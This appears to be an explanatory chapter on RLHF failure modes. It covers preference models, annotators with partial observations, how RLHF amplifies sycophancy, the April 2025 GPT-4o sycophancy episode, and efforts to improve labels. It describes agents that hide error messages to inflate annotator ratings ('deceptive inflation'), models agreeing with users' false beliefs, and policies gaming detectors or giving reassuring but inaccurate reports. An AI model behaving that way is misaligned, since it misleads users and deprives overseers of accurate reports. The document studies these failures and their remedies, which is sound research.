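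Using this as the reward does little harm. A policy that always takes the best action gets a total reward of 0, and no policy can do better, so the optimal policies are the same as under the true reward. The mistake is equivalent to potential shaping with V* as the potential. Training also becomes easier, because the best action in each state has the highest immediate reward.

This result can fail when there are estimation errors. If the best action in some states gets a score slightly above 0, a policy may be able to collect a positive total by going around a loop, and would then gain from never finishing the task. The severity of the problem depends on the highest total available from any loop.

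The two models agree when a language model answers a single prompt. Both responses start from the same state and end the episode, so they differ in regret by as much as they differ in reward. In a longer conversation, an annotator may prefer a clarifying question because it leads to a better answer later. Standard RLHF treats each response as if nothing followed it. This can be reasonable if preferences reflect regret, because the annotator's judgement then already accounts for later turns, and the policy only has to maximise the score of its next response.

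### When annotators see only part of what happened

A systematic error can do far more damage if annotators lack important information. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse an annotator who sees only part of what a system did and forms a belief about the rest. The annotator then chooses by expected return under that belief:

P(first preferred) = σ(E[G | o₁] − E[G | o₂]),

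where G is the true return and o₁ and o₂ are what the annotator sees of the two sequences. With unlimited labels and observations that follow deterministically from what happened, the fit gives each sequence the return it appears to have. Policy training then maximises how good the behaviour looks.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose annotators who see nothing in the log believe there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried the installation.

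| What happened | What the annotator sees | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation worked | Success message | 3 | 3 |
| It failed and the error was visible | Error message | −2 | −2 |
| It failed and the agent hid the error | Nothing | −4 | −0.4 |
| The agent never tried | Nothing | 0 | −0.4 |

Suppose half of all attempts succeed. An agent that leaves errors visible has an average true reward and an average fitted reward of 0.5. An agent that hides them has an average true reward of −0.5, which is worse than not trying, but an average fitted reward of 1.3. Policy training therefore favours hiding errors, and would stop doing so only if annotators believed that more than half of empty logs came from hidden failures.

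Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Compared with a truly optimal policy, the trained policy looks better to annotators, and they overestimate it more. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which a policy sacrifices true reward to stop annotators underestimating it. For example, an agent might fill the log with unwanted detail because sceptical annotators would otherwise assume it had skipped a step. A policy that is optimal for the fitted reward but not for the true one must show at least one of these failures relative to any truly optimal policy that is not also optimal for the fitted reward.

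More careful reading would help annotators who miss a visible error, as in Xing's model of limited attention, but it can't reveal an error that never appears in the log. Lang and colleagues show that the argument also applies to DPO, which skips the separate reward model, because its implicit reward is fitted to the same choices.

If developers knew what annotators believed in each case, they could include those beliefs in the likelihood. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated annotators in four small cases where ordinary RLHF failed, and the method found the optimal policy in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the labels did not fully determine the return. In the installation example, a successful attempt looks the same whether or not the agent was ready to hide errors. The labels can therefore determine only an average reward for the two kinds of success,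 and some reward functions that fit the labels perfectly would still favour hiding errors.

When the labels determine the return, small mistakes in modelling the annotators' beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred return. But beliefs may differ from person to person, and nobody forms a complete belief about the state of a complex computer system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations about only the features that affect the reward.

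### A preference for agreement

Annotators can also favour the wrong response even when they can see all the relevant text. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace how a bias in the labels changes the policy.

For a prompt that contains a false belief, let A be 1 if a response agrees with it and 0 if the response corrects it. The optimal policy changes the probability of agreement by

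P(agree under π*) − P(agree under π_ref) = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / Z.

Here Z is the average of e^(r/β), and both the average and the covariance are over responses from the reference policy. The identity holds because π* multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β)/Z, so the new rate of agreement is the average of A · e^(r/β), divided by Z. Subtracting the old rate, the average of A, leaves the covariance divided by Z.

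Suppose the reference policy agrees 20% of the time, and agreeing responses all have a reward 0.5 higher than corrections. The optimal policy then agrees 29% of the time at β = 1 and 97% at β = 0.1. Shapira and colleagues note that a reference policy that almost never agrees leaves little to amplify. But this protection weakens quickly as β falls. At β = 0.1, the same reward gap would raise an agreement rate of 0.1% to 13%.

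When β is large, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so whether the rate of agreement rises or falls depends on whether agreeing responses have a higher average reward than corrections. When β is small, the highest rewards matter most. Suppose the reference policy agrees half the time and every agreeing response has a reward of 1. A tenth of the corrections are excellent, with a reward of 3, and the rest have a reward of 0. Agreement has the higher average reward, and its rate rises to 55% at β = 2. But the rate falls to 48% at β = 1 and almost to zero at β = 0.1, because the policy shifts more probability to the excellent corrections.

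Shapira and colleagues consider pairs of responses drawn from the reference policy, one agreeing with the user and one correcting the user. They define the tilt towards agreement as the average log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response. If Bradley–Terry holds, the tilt equals the difference in average fitted reward between agreeing and correcting responses, so a positive tilt means that training with a large enough β increases sycophancy.

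Counting wins is not enough to find the tilt. If 90% of agreeing responses have log-odds of 1 against every correction and the other 10% have log-odds of −10, agreeing responses win 66% of the comparisons, but the tilt is −0.1. If Bradley–Terry doesn't hold, a small positive tilt also doesn't guarantee that agreement gets a higher average reward. For example, if the true and fitted probabilities all lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and the fit is off by 0.02 on average, the theorem guarantees this only when the tilt exceeds 0.22.

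Annotators might favour responses that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. If they favour agreement because it seems kinder, a dataset with equal numbers of prompts from both sides of a debate wouldn't remove the problem, because annotators would favour whichever side the user took.

Shapira and colleagues looked for the resulting gap in three public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. The prompts came from standard question sets. In some, the user suggested an answer, such as to the question of whether muscle can turn into fat, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate.

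The reward models gave corrective responses the higher average reward on most prompts, but supportive responses scored higher on roughly 30–40%, and errors at that rate could still affect many users. The two sets of instructions may also have produced responses that differed in length, confidence or warmth, which the experiment didn't control for. Not every prompt contained a clear misconception, since one asked for the model's favourite colour.

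Shapira and colleagues next used best-of-n sampling to test whether the gap predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by the direction of the gap and sampled new responses from a different model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell on the others. Some relationship was likely because the same reward model defined the groups and picked the responses. But the gap was measured on instructed responses, and it still predicted the direction of change in responses written without those instructions. A public version of the second model, trained with PPO, was also more sycophantic than its starting point, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of the measured gap.

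As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief:

λ = max{0, β log(m₁/m₀)},

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's agreeing responses and m₀ is the average over its corrections. In the example where agreeing responses have a reward 0.5 higher, λ is 0.5 and the rate of agreement returns to 20%. Of all the policies that agree no more often than the reference policy, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary optimum. The penalty prevents an increase in sycophancy but doesn't remove what was already there.

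Shapira and colleagues derive the penalty but do not test it in training, though they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The penalty requires a detector for responses that endorse a false belief, including by implication or selective framing, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

A similar problem appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that several changes, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together probably weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

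### What better labels can correct

A defender of RLHF can reply that these are faults in particular labels, and that developers can collect better ones. This reply is strongest where annotators have the information they need but use it differently than the likelihood assumes.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can learn to choose according to an assumed model, using three changes to the delivery game experiment. The first showed people each segment's partial return or regret, which is possible only when developers already know the reward. The second taught people to calculate one of these quantities and use it in their choices. The third changed only the question, asking people which path had better immediate outcomes, or which reflected better decision-making, instead of which they preferred.

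| Change | Model to follow | Choices closer to the model? | Near-optimal policies more often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Displaying the quantity | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching, same game | Partial return | Yes | No |
| Teaching, same game | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching, then a new game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching, then a new game | Regret | No | Yes |
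| New question | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | No clear change | Yes |

Teaching worked well within one game, but what people learned about regret did not carry over to a new one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out. People were also already fairly close to the regret model without any teaching, which left less room for improvement.

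Labels that followed the assumed model more closely did not always lead to better policies. People trained to judge by partial return did so in the original game, but their labels produced worse policies than those from untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the rewards that partial return leaves undetermined. Consistent annotators are therefore most useful when the chosen model also allows the reward to be identified from their labels.

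Wording had small and sometimes unexpected effects. In a version of the game with random teleportation, one question was meant to make people judge a segment by its expected outcome, including luck, but it significantly shifted their choices towards regret. The practical experiments had only nine or ten people per condition. The researchers had taught everyone the true reward, so they could check whether a change helped. A developer collecting opinions on essays or medical advice could not easily do this.

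Instructions could also address sycophancy, for example by telling annotators to check a claim before rewarding a response that supports it. But annotators may not follow the instructions. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert asks whether annotators apply the instructions or their own values, and notes that outsiders usually can't check how much a company's written guidelines affect its labels or its final model.

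Expert annotators should make fewer mistakes about facts and about which decision was best. They would help most when labels are biased because annotators share the user's misconception, and less when the bias comes from wanting to be kind. The GPT-4o update gives limited evidence for consulting experts. Before its release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly wrong, but tests with ordinary users were positive, and the company relied on those tests. However, the experts had not explicitly identified sycophancy, and they were testing a finished model, so the case doesn't show that expert labels would have prevented the problem.

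An easier change would be to have someone other than the user judge the responses. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this would reduce sycophancy, because people who label answers to their own questions are more likely to share the mistaken belief in the prompt. They haven't tested this conjecture, and an independent annotator could still hold the same belief or prefer a supportive tone.

Annotators need to see more to detect what an agent has hidden, however expert or independent they are. Lang and colleagues suggest combining cheap labels based on partial information with expensive ones based on a full record, or letting annotators question the policy about what it did. Questioning helps only if the policy's answers are accurate, and Lang and colleagues describe getting a model to report the information it has as an unsolved problem. If annotators reward reassuring answers that they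 can't check, training can make the policy's answers, like the rest of its behaviour, look better than they are.

Developers can also replace some human choices with automatic checks. In Lambert's example, a prompt asks for a description of the ocean in lowercase letters. Developers generate one response with the lowercase instruction and one without it, and a program confirms which one is in lowercase. A correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem make a similar pair. Lambert reports that these pairs can work better than judgements of quality in such narrow areas. They avoid annotators' mistakes and their wish to agree with the user, but the lowercase check would also pass a false or badly written description.
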